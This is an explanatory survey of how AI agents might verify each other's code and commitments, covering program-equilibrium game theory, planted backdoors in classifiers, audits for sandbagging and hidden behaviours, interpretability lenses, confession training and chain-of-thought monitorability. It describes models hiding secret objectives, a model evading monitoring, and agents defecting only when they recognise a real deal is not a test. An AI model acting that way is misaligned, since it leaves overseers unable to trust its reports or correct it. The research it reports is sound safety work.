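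Such an arbitrator would be harder to fool with a false copy, because it wouldn't depend on the file an agent chose to submit. Leskelä expects it to rely partly on an agent's origins and history and on small inconsistencies in the agent's behaviour. She doubts it could judge an agent from its structure alone, since people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. A commenter replied that, as far as they knew, researchers have mapped the worm's connections but not measured their strengths. An arbitrator that had an AI's weights would know both the connections and their strengths, so judging an AI from its structure may be easier than the worm example suggests.

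An arbitrator has to stay well ahead of the agents it judges, so it must keep growing as they improve. Using it for many deals would help justify the resources this takes. Two agents that cooperate in the running example gain 2 between them compared with mutual defection, so if building and running an arbitrator took 1,000, agents would recover that after 500 such deals. Leskelä thinks that agents might need an arbitrator only during an unstable early period, before they have made their most valuable commitments. But the agents still have to watch each other build it, so it has all the risks of joint construction, and a hidden flaw would affect every deal it judged.

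### What one inspection cannot settle

Even if B confirms that A's code is genuine, A can rewrite itself the next day. B can reduce this risk by asking for a fresh attestation or proof whenever A acts, and by making each stage of the deal depend on the last. A commenter on Leskelä's post suggested that an agent could commit itself, perhaps through a blockchain (a public record that no single party can alter), to using one particular network whose behaviour others had verified. Such arrangements hold only while B can still withhold something that A wants. If the deal gives A enough power to take the rest by force, A can stop sending proofs.

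A might also have prepared its surroundings before B arrived. It could have hired an agent to seize B's resources next year, then deleted its own memory of doing so. B would find conditional cooperation in A's code and no lie in A's memory. B could ask A to disclose everything it has ever arranged, but Leskelä thinks requiring agents to hide no relevant facts is impossibly strict, because even tiny differences between what two agents know can matter. B would do better to investigate A's past and to prefer deals that such preparations couldn't ruin.

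A may also be one copy among many. It could let B read and copy everything on the machine it communicates from, all of it genuine, while a more powerful version waits offline until a certain date. One participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggested that the parties audit each other's computer logs. Logs could show that the agreed program is running, but not that nothing else is. So if A's machines have a capacity of 100 and the program uses 60, B could demand that A use the other 40 to solve puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Another participant objected that A might have a better algorithm or a hardware trick that let it solve them faster than B expected, leaving it with spare capacity. A would also be defenceless while solving them. The first participant could imagine the method working only for short periods, or where one side was much stronger, as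 when a feudal lord gives his vassals so much work that they have no time to plot. The method also can't work if B doesn't know how many machines A has.

People who run an AI on their own machines loaded the weights themselves, so they know which network is running unless the AI has copied itself elsewhere or altered what they see. They may still not understand the network. The AI has a harder time checking the people it bargains with, because they have no source code to show and it may know only what they choose to tell it about themselves.

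### Trusting what an agent will turn into

An honest agent may be unable to promise much about its own future. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action keeps its agreement, and wants to build a more capable successor that works the same way. It can't foresee each of the successor's actions, because the successor will know things it doesn't. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves will keep the agreement really does keep it. If both use the same formal system, this guarantee has the form □P → P for every statement P that an action keeps the agreement, where □P means that P is provable. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only when it can already prove P. So the agent can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, even though both reason the same way. It can prove this for a successor with a weaker system, but that successor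 could do the same only for one weaker still. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle concerns proof, so an agent might settle for high confidence instead, but that confidence falls with each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of losing the commitment, the chance that it survives 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A partner that relies on a long-term promise also relies on every later version of the agent that made it. DUPOC avoids the difficulty because it has to prove only that one partner will take one action.

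*Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that trusting a successor and trusting a partner are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs another agent's actions to serve its own goals, but can't fully understand that other agent, which is as complex and powerful as itself. It concludes that an agent might as well judge a proposed change to itself with the same code it uses to judge strangers. A good theory of cooperation would then also explain how an agent could safely modify itself, and neither problem could be much easier than the other. The proof that two DUPOCs cooperate might suggest a way around the Löbian obstacle.

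Commenters pointed out that an agent can create its successor inside a simulated environment and examine every part of it, so the successor can't show it a false copy, whereas a stranger can. The argument therefore holds for predicting what a powerful mind will do, but it doesn't address how to know which mind one is dealing with. Someone else objected that even creators can misjudge what they create, as parents do, particularly once it has had experiences they didn't observe.

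This difference explains the appeal of joint construction, in which two strangers design a successor together, so that the agent they must trust is one they both helped design. They can then be fairly sure what code it starts with. If they want it to keep improving itself, however, they both face the Löbian obstacle, and if they have merged into it, both will have shut down before it first rewrites its code.

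## Whether a neural network can make itself readable

Even if a partner has confirmed that it holds an AI system's real weights, the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, it still has to work out what the system will do. Unlike DUPOC, which is a few lines of instructions that include when to defect, a language model has billions of weights, none of which is an instruction. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, and the model produces its answer through many layers of these calculations. Someone reading one weight a second would need about 2,200 years to read all the weights in a 70-billion-weight model, and would still understand very little about how it works.

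The main difficulty is interpreting the neurons, rather than the network's length. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company OpenAI, explains that neurons activate in patterns that don't correspond to concepts people would recognise. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a network approximates a much larger and tidier network with the neurons it has. Each neuron then takes part in many unrelated tasks, and no behaviour has its own separate part of the network. So if an agent publishes its weights, a partner can run it on any input but can't read from the weights what it would do in a situation nobody has tried.

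### What no inspector can do

By Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it ever defects. The same is true of any other property of what programs do, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program ever defects. Take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q, ignores its output, and then defects. The new program defects exactly when Q finishes, so you could use the procedure to tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

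By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. An agent that wants to be trusted can largely avoid this problem, because only its own program has to be checkable. Anyone can verify a program that ignores its input and cooperates, and an agent can write itself in a restricted form that comes with a proof of its behavior. A single pass through a neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so a partner could in principle test every input up to a given length. In practice this would take too much work, because a model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Rice's theorem matters more for an agent that runs a network repeatedly with a growing memory, which behaves more like an ordinary program.

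Cryptography limits an inspector's ability to find what somebody has deliberately hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The firm plants a *backdoor*, which lets it use a secret key to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier gives the answer the firm wants.

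One of their proofs covers any classifier but assumes the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, no feasible amount of computing will find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. An inspector who has seen some doctored applications still can't make a new one.

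In their other proof, the inspector can see the whole model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those trained with random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of neuron. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the result from a clean model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof doesn't extend to the many-layered networks behind today's language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open which other training methods have the same weakness.

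If large networks can contain undetectable backdoors, an exploiter could publish a network that behaves like a conditional cooperator until it receives a secret signal. A partner might still be safe if it could check how the network was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and that the trainer prove it followed the procedure. Two agents that build a successor together could do both. This is harder for an agent that has already been trained, because it would need training records that its partner trusts. Trying to remove a backdoor from a finished network is less reliable. Backdoors based on digital signatures can survive further training, and adding random noise to the inputs works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

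### What auditors find

Most neural networks are hard to read even when nobody has hidden anything in them. To measure how hard, researchers train a model to hide something and ask other people to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify them. To win, it had to give every such model at least a 90 per cent probability of underperforming deliberately, give every other model no more than 50 per cent, and support its identifications with evidence that a referee found clear enough. The blue team's ten methods included questioning the models, examining their internal activity and retraining them. None reliably identified the underperformers, according to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

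In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained them not to confess. The investigator could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

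| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Also choose the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a helper model to generate a wide variety of prompts, and don't look inside the model being audited. Tools that did look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but gave almost no help with models that had learned their behaviour from examples of it. Sometimes a tool found good evidence but the investigator didn't recognise it among the noise.

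These results suggest that, for now, a partner who receives an agent's weights benefits mainly from running the agent in unusual ways that a chat service may not allow. They don't suggest that a partner could confirm that an honest agent is hiding nothing. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would have wrongly accused a model without one. An investigator that guesses correctly one time in ten also doesn't know which guess is correct.

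### Reading the words behind an answer

A newer method reads some of a model's intermediate steps as words. The researchers at Anthropic who wrote *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model holds a long list of numbers, *h*, at each layer and each position in the text. The lens measures how a small change in *h* would alter the corresponding list *h*′ in the final layer, at the same position or any later one, and averages the answer over a thousand prompts:

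*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*.

Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that *h* would tend to make the model output sooner or later, whether or not it does so this time. Averaging removes effects specific to any one prompt.

The words seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. They also tried the lens on a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. When they gave it an ordinary programming request, the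 lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" before the model had written anything. The lens can also show that a model has recognised that it is being tested.

This is much closer than an audit by conversation to Hall's proposal that machines publish their motives. But the patterns that the lens reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold only a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed them, the model could hardly do any multi-step reasoning, yet it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Planning to break an agreement would probably require the kind of reasoning that the lens picks up, but breaking agreements out of habit might not. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

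A model also has some control over these patterns. When the researchers told a model not to think about a concept, the concept appeared less strongly than when they told the model to think about it, but much more strongly than when they didn't mention it. Such leaks help a partner, but later models may not have them.

### Training models to report on themselves

Asking a model about its goals would be simpler, if its answers were reliable. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and then admitted it when asked. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking flights on one airline even when they were far more expensive, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before the training, it always denied having one. Afterwards,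 its answers showed almost perfectly whether it had one, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of secrets caught with the share of admissions that are true, and 1 is the maximum.) When questioned further, it revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

The trained model was more open about its secret objectives but pursued them as successfully as before. The objectives were written in its instructions, so it only had to repeat them. A motive that a model picked up in training may be much harder for it to describe.

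OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of a related method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. After answering, the model writes a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty, whatever it reveals about the answer. In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*. Its confessions became more accurate during training, even as it got better at fooling a weak judge with its answers.

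The separate reward removes the motive to lie, but a negotiation would bring it back, because an exploiter that confesses to its partner loses the deal. The habit of confessing would therefore have to survive in situations where it harms the agent, and the agent would have to be unable or unwilling to train it away.

Shenoy and colleagues instead give the inspector a tool for making a network describe itself. They train hundreds of variants of a base model, each with known peculiarities, and then train one small add-on, an *introspection adapter*, that makes each variant describe its own peculiarity when asked. The adapter often produces a correct description even when attached to a variant it was not trained on. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best tool at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues had measured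 58 per cent for their best tool, so the gain may be small.

The adapter was less effective at revealing a motive behind a set of behaviours. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model that exploited flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and that concealed this aim. Shenoy and colleagues asked a replica 100 questions with the adapter attached. Its answers disclosed 16 of its 52 odd behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned the aim that connected them. A partner would learn a good deal from such a list about what the model does in familiar situations, but would need to know the aim to predict what it will do in new ones.

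An adapter also describes only part of a model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a model's weights as a base model plus the changes made by later training, and the adapter learns to answer questions about those changes. When Shenoy and colleagues put a hidden behaviour into the base model, the rate at which the adapter revealed it fell from 22–26 per cent to 8–10 per cent. The method therefore suits a partner who already knows and trusts the base model, and is of little use with a rival whose base model is secret. It works better on larger models. In one family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion, although the behaviours tested resembled the ones used in training.

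### Building networks that are easier to follow

All of these methods take the network as it is. The refactoring prediction, in which agents rebuild themselves so that others can read them, requires a different sort of network. Gao and colleagues built one by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

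They tested the models on 20 simple Python programming tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part, called the *circuit* for that task, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary network of similar ability. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text.

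A researcher needed about a day to understand a circuit of this sort. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. A partner wants to be able to predict behavior it hasn't observed in this way, though a reader could also use such knowledge to trick the agent it reads. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary networks.

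Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not kept sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Making a network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, so the trade-off between the two isn't fixed. But the researchers also think very capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description fits.

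An agent might keep its ordinary network and train a second, sparse network to explain it. Gao and colleagues began work on this with *bridges*, which translate between the two networks' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's record of which quotation mark had opened and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker on another task. A partner that read the sparse network would still have to trust that the two networks correspond in the situations that matter, and an exploiter would have a strong reason to let them differ there. Gao and colleagues suggest saving effort by building sparse networks only for narrow subjects such as deception.

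Making only part of the agent readable would take even less effort. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers modular designs, in which others can examine separate parts of an agent's thinking more or less independently. Leskelä doubts that the parts of an effective agent could be separate enough. An agent could use trustworthy modules in underhand ways. For example, suppose a small, readable module makes the final choice and cooperates whenever the partner seems likely to cooperate, but a large, opaque module estimates how likely that is. If the opaque module gives a low estimate whenever the agent has a lot to gain by defecting, the agent will defect even though the readable module works as described. The partner would have to check the estimate as well, which might be possible in a simple deal where both sides see the same evidence.

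Leskelä also discusses the more hopeful argument that, because many different models can often do the same task about equally well, some of them are probably readable. She thinks this may be true for analysing a set of data but applies poorly to general intelligence, particularly when agents compete and computing is scarce. For example, an agent that needed 100 times the computing to be readable would accept this only for deals worth more than everything else it could do with that computing, or for a few small decisions within a deal.

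### Keeping the reasoning in plain language

Many current models already write out their reasoning in ordinary language, as a *chain of thought*, before they answer a hard question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the opportunity exists because a model has to write down its steps to complete sufficiently difficult tasks, so a reader can look for an intention to misbehave. It is fragile because developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by adopting designs in which models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

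Keeping a model's written reasoning readable may take deliberate work. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to intervene in training, or train another model to translate the reasoning into text that people can monitor. They would also have to find out what the model can do without writing its reasoning down, since people reading the text wouldn't see that.

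In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, stated that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this by giving a second model the chain of thought and asking it what Astra had done. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most of the decline arose because Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed on longer chains of thought, though it remained in a few settings.

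Astra could also shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. OpenAI asked the models to follow a restriction while reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can do this might be able to write its reasoning with its readers in mind. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

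OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside innocent text, so the danger may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It judged Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, and a monitor that saw only Astra's actions performed better than it had with the earlier model. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

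Even so, the decline gives reason to doubt that readable reasoning will last by itself. Models wrote out their steps because they needed to, and more capable models need to less often. The results for longer chains suggest that developers might recover some readability by making a model reason at greater length, but that takes more time and computing, and the added text may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. The extra work also grows with ability, because a more capable model could have skipped more of the steps it writes out.

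### Who makes the changes

People made all the deliberate changes in these experiments. Researchers deleted the weights, trained the adapters, rewarded the confessions and assembled the 770 exchanges, using other models to generate and check the questions. None of these changes came from a model trying to win trust, and the experiments weren't designed to allow that. The patterns that the Jacobian lens reads are a partial exception, because nobody designed them. They emerged in training, apparently because a shared store of concepts is useful for reasoning, and their readability was a side effect. Astra's reasoning also became shorter without anyone trying to make it opaque.

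In some of OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra tried to evade monitoring simply because it knew about the monitoring, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. The settings were artificial and Astra had nothing to gain from a partner's trust, so the tests provide little evidence of what it would do if it stood to benefit from being open.

To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to let a model edit itself or train a successor, offer it deals that require it to be readable, and let it choose. They would also need to know whether the model can make the change. A model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack, but Anthropic found that it reports much less well on activity outside the small part that the lens reads. A model trying to rewrite its own weights in a readable form would therefore start with much the same problem as its partner, although it could experiment on itself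 without anyone's permission. Training a readable successor looks easier, because Gao and colleagues have already shown how to do it on a small scale.

Anthropic's researchers used another method to produce something close to a visible change of motive. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal activity. When the researchers removed those patterns, most of the improvement disappeared, so the patterns were helping to produce it. An agent that could train itself this way might adopt a commitment and let a partner use the lens to watch that commitment affect its behaviour. The partner would still have to judge whether anything in the other nine-tenths of the network could override the commitment.

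## How much a partner must see, and what experiments show

A partner that can read only a tenth of an agent's neural network, or only its written reasoning, has some evidence about what the agent will do but can't be certain. The theory of programs that read each other doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each program receives its partner's full text. Duclaux and colleagues, who settled the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, extend the theory to agents that see less than the full text.

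### Acting on a belief about the partner

In their model, A and B each submit a program from a known list. A's program receives a belief about which program B submitted, rather than that program's text. The belief gives a probability to each program on the list. A rule called a *transparency map*, written τ, fixes this belief: if B submits the program π, A's program receives τ(π). If τ(π) always gives probability 1 to π itself, A knows exactly which program B submitted. If τ(π) is the same for every π, A learns nothing and is in effect playing the ordinary game. Most real partners would fall in between. They might know, for example, how an agent answered some questions or which company trained it.

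A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level between 0 and 1. DUPOC works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total is at least its caution level. Suppose DUPOC assigns probability 0.7 to its partner being another DUPOC and 0.3 to it being a plain defector. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.6 and defects if it is 0.8. With the higher level it may defect against a partner that would have cooperated, and with the lower level it can cooperate with a defector and get a payoff of 0, which never happens to a DUPOC that reads its partner's actual text.

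### Changes that leave no trace

An *undetectable deviation* is a change in what an agent does that changes nothing its partner can observe. The main theorem is that if both players can always make such deviations, the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection.

To put this formally, let τ(π) be the belief that B's program receives when A submits π. A has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that A might submit, every belief μ that A's program might receive about B, and every action x, there is a program ρ such that:

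1. τ(ρ) = τ(π), so B's program receives the same belief as before, and
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

If the same holds for B, and we set aside randomised choices, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

The running example shows why. Suppose A and B both cooperate. A could swap its program for one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not stable. It is also not stable for one player to cooperate while the other defects, because the cooperator could make the same kind of swap and get 1 instead of 0. Only mutual defection is stable, because two plain defectors ignore whatever they see.

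In this game, one unreadable player is enough to prevent cooperation. If only A has undetectable deviations, then by the argument above, A still defects in any stable outcome. B gets 0 by cooperating with a defector and could get at least 1 by submitting a plain defector, so B defects too. So if a person couldn't read an AI system, making herself perfectly readable to it would not make cooperation stable in a one-off deal.

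The theorem also suggests that how much a partner sees matters less than whether what it sees bears on the decision. B might know who built A, how large it is and what nine-tenths of its code does, but if the remaining tenth can reverse A's choice, A can still defect without B seeing it. If B knew only that A would lose a large deposit by defecting, that would be enough.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the theorem with black-box tests, in which B can't look inside A but can test it on a set of inputs. A can behave differently on any other input without B knowing. Testing therefore deters opportunism only if A can't distinguish test inputs from those in the actual deal. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem with evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that someone is testing them.

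The more often A can recognise a real deal, the less a test protects B. Suppose B tests a copy of A once, and cooperates in the real deal only if the copy cooperated. If A can't tell the test from the deal and defects with probability *r* each time, it gets 2(1 − *r*) + *r* = 2 − *r* on average, so it does best never to defect. If A instead recognises one real deal in ten, it can defect in those and cooperate everywhere else. It then passes every test and gets 2.1 on average, while B gets 1.8, which is still better than the 1 B would get from mutual defection. Relying on the test becomes worse for B than mutual defection only when A recognises more than half of the real deals.

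Small, routine deals are easy to imitate in a test, but a deal that gives an AI system lasting control over something important is much harder to imitate. The system may also have more to gain by breaking such a deal.

### How much is enough in simulations

Duclaux and colleagues repeated their simulations of eight programs at different levels of transparency, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Four of the programs are DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The other four simulate their partner against simple opponents. One of these does whatever its partner would do to an unconditional cooperator.

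In these simulations, a program's belief about its partner favours programs that resemble the real one. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways. One counts how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They defined the level of transparency *t* as the share of the initial uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes on average:

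*t* = 1 − *H*/log₂ *N*.

Here *N* is the number of programs and *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With eight programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At *t* = 2/3, one bit remains, as if the partner were equally likely to be either of two programs.

At each caution level from 0.5 upwards, full cooperation first became an equilibrium at a particular level of transparency:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, signals from behaviour | Equally likely programs this would leave | Transparency needed, signals from code |
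|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The third column shows the remaining uncertainty in the behavioural case as a number of equally likely programs, 8^(1 − *t*). At a caution level of 0.8, cooperation begins when a partner has narrowed the eight programs to about three, so partners need to identify the exact program only if they insist on certainty.

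The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a caution level of 0.8 and signals from behaviour, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection. At *t* = 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from three narrow ranges where the mix of programs kept cycling and both sides cooperated only about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency only makes cooperation possible. The simulated populations reached cooperation because cooperative programs earned more.

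These thresholds probably make partial transparency look more effective than it would be against a determined exploiter. Deviations can go undetected only if at least two programs share every appearance, one for each action. In the simulations, even a faint signal gives each of the eight programs a slightly different belief, so no two look exactly alike. Cooperation fails at low transparency because the programs ignore differences too small to cross their caution level. None of the eight was written to resemble DUPOC as closely as possible and then defect, but a real exploiter could write such a program. The simulations also use the same caution level for every program, whereas real agents would choose their own.

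The single threshold at each caution level also depends on an assumption about the unsolved logic problem that affects some of DUPOC's matches. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels fully cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more information always allows more cooperation. It helps a program detect deviations, but it also changes the program's input and so may change its behaviour.

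### Seeing only how similar two agents are

An agent may learn something useful about its partner without forming any belief about the partner's program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models a setting in which each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might notice that the same code base produced them both.

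Suppose each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the observed difference is just the noise, which never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

Now suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it will sometimes defect. This also creates a gap of 0.1. A now cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 per cent of the time. B, whose threshold is still 1, cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 per cent of the time. In the running example, A gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 2 whenever B does. On average it gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, so it has no reason to lower its threshold. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and defecting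 on a cooperator were worth 4, A would still gain 0.2 but would lose 0.3, leaving it worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's. With the right measure of difference, agents that see only a number for how different they are can sustain the same outcomes as agents that read each other's full code. These include outcomes with unequal payoffs, but sustaining those requires contrived measures. Suppose instead that the measure treats both players alike, rates exact copies as most similar, and reveals nothing more about an agent when the difference is large. In games like the running example, if one equilibrium is best for both players, it then gives them equal payoffs. Seeing less can make it easier to settle on a fair agreement, because two agents that treat each other differently can't be very similar.

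The measure has to compare how the agents make this particular decision. If it compared their whole code, an exploiter could copy everything except the line that chooses the action. The same problem arises if two AI systems know only that they belong to the same model family, because someone could retrain one of them to defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means approximating a complicated function, and alternately trained two networks to do as well as possible against each other. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks.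 Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

The first training gave each network a tendency to cooperate with similar partners, and the second weakened that tendency. Without the first, a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar partners, because no partner does the same in return. Early conditional cooperators in Gauthier's model face the same problem. The result is evidence against the idea that agents would start cooperating conditionally just by adapting to each other, although an agent that understood the theory could choose to do so.

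### Plans that may leak

An agent's plans might also become visible by accident. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a large penalty *p*. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but believes that the decision will leak with probability *e*. Each also believes that the other firm will sue if it learns of a plan to sue. Neither firm sues if *pe* is greater than *r*. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

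In the running example, a leak has to be more likely than not, as in the earlier case of a partner who might notice a planned defection. Both results assume that the partner was otherwise certain to cooperate. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, drop that assumption. Let *b* be what an agent gains when its partner cooperates, *c* what it gives up by cooperating itself, *α* the chance that its partner would notice a change of plan, and *β* the chance that the partner means to cooperate. Then an agent that intends to cooperate should do so only if

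*αβb* > *c*.

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, *αβ* must be more than one half. If a change of plan has an 80 per cent chance of showing, the agent should cooperate only if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure of its partner. If the chance is 60 per cent, it must be more than 83 per cent sure. If the partner's cooperation is worth 10 instead of 2, *αβ* only has to exceed 0.1. So the visibility an agreement needs depends on the stakes, and an agent that is only partly transparent can be trustworthy in a deal where it would lose much more from its partner's defection than it would gain from its own.

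Halpern and Pass show that a common belief in everyone's rationality, which would persist even if a player changed its plan, initially rules out an action only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other action. Cooperation survives this test because cooperating can bring 2 and defecting can bring 1. Defection also survives, and Halpern and Pass don't claim that players who may leak their plans will cooperate.

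These models depend on what an agent believes about its own visibility, and that belief can be wrong. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. This could make people more cooperative than their actual visibility justifies. An AI system that knew exactly how little its partners could read of it would not make this mistake. A system unsure whether people could read it might cooperate for the same reason as the firms, even if nobody could.

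### Language models that read each other's code

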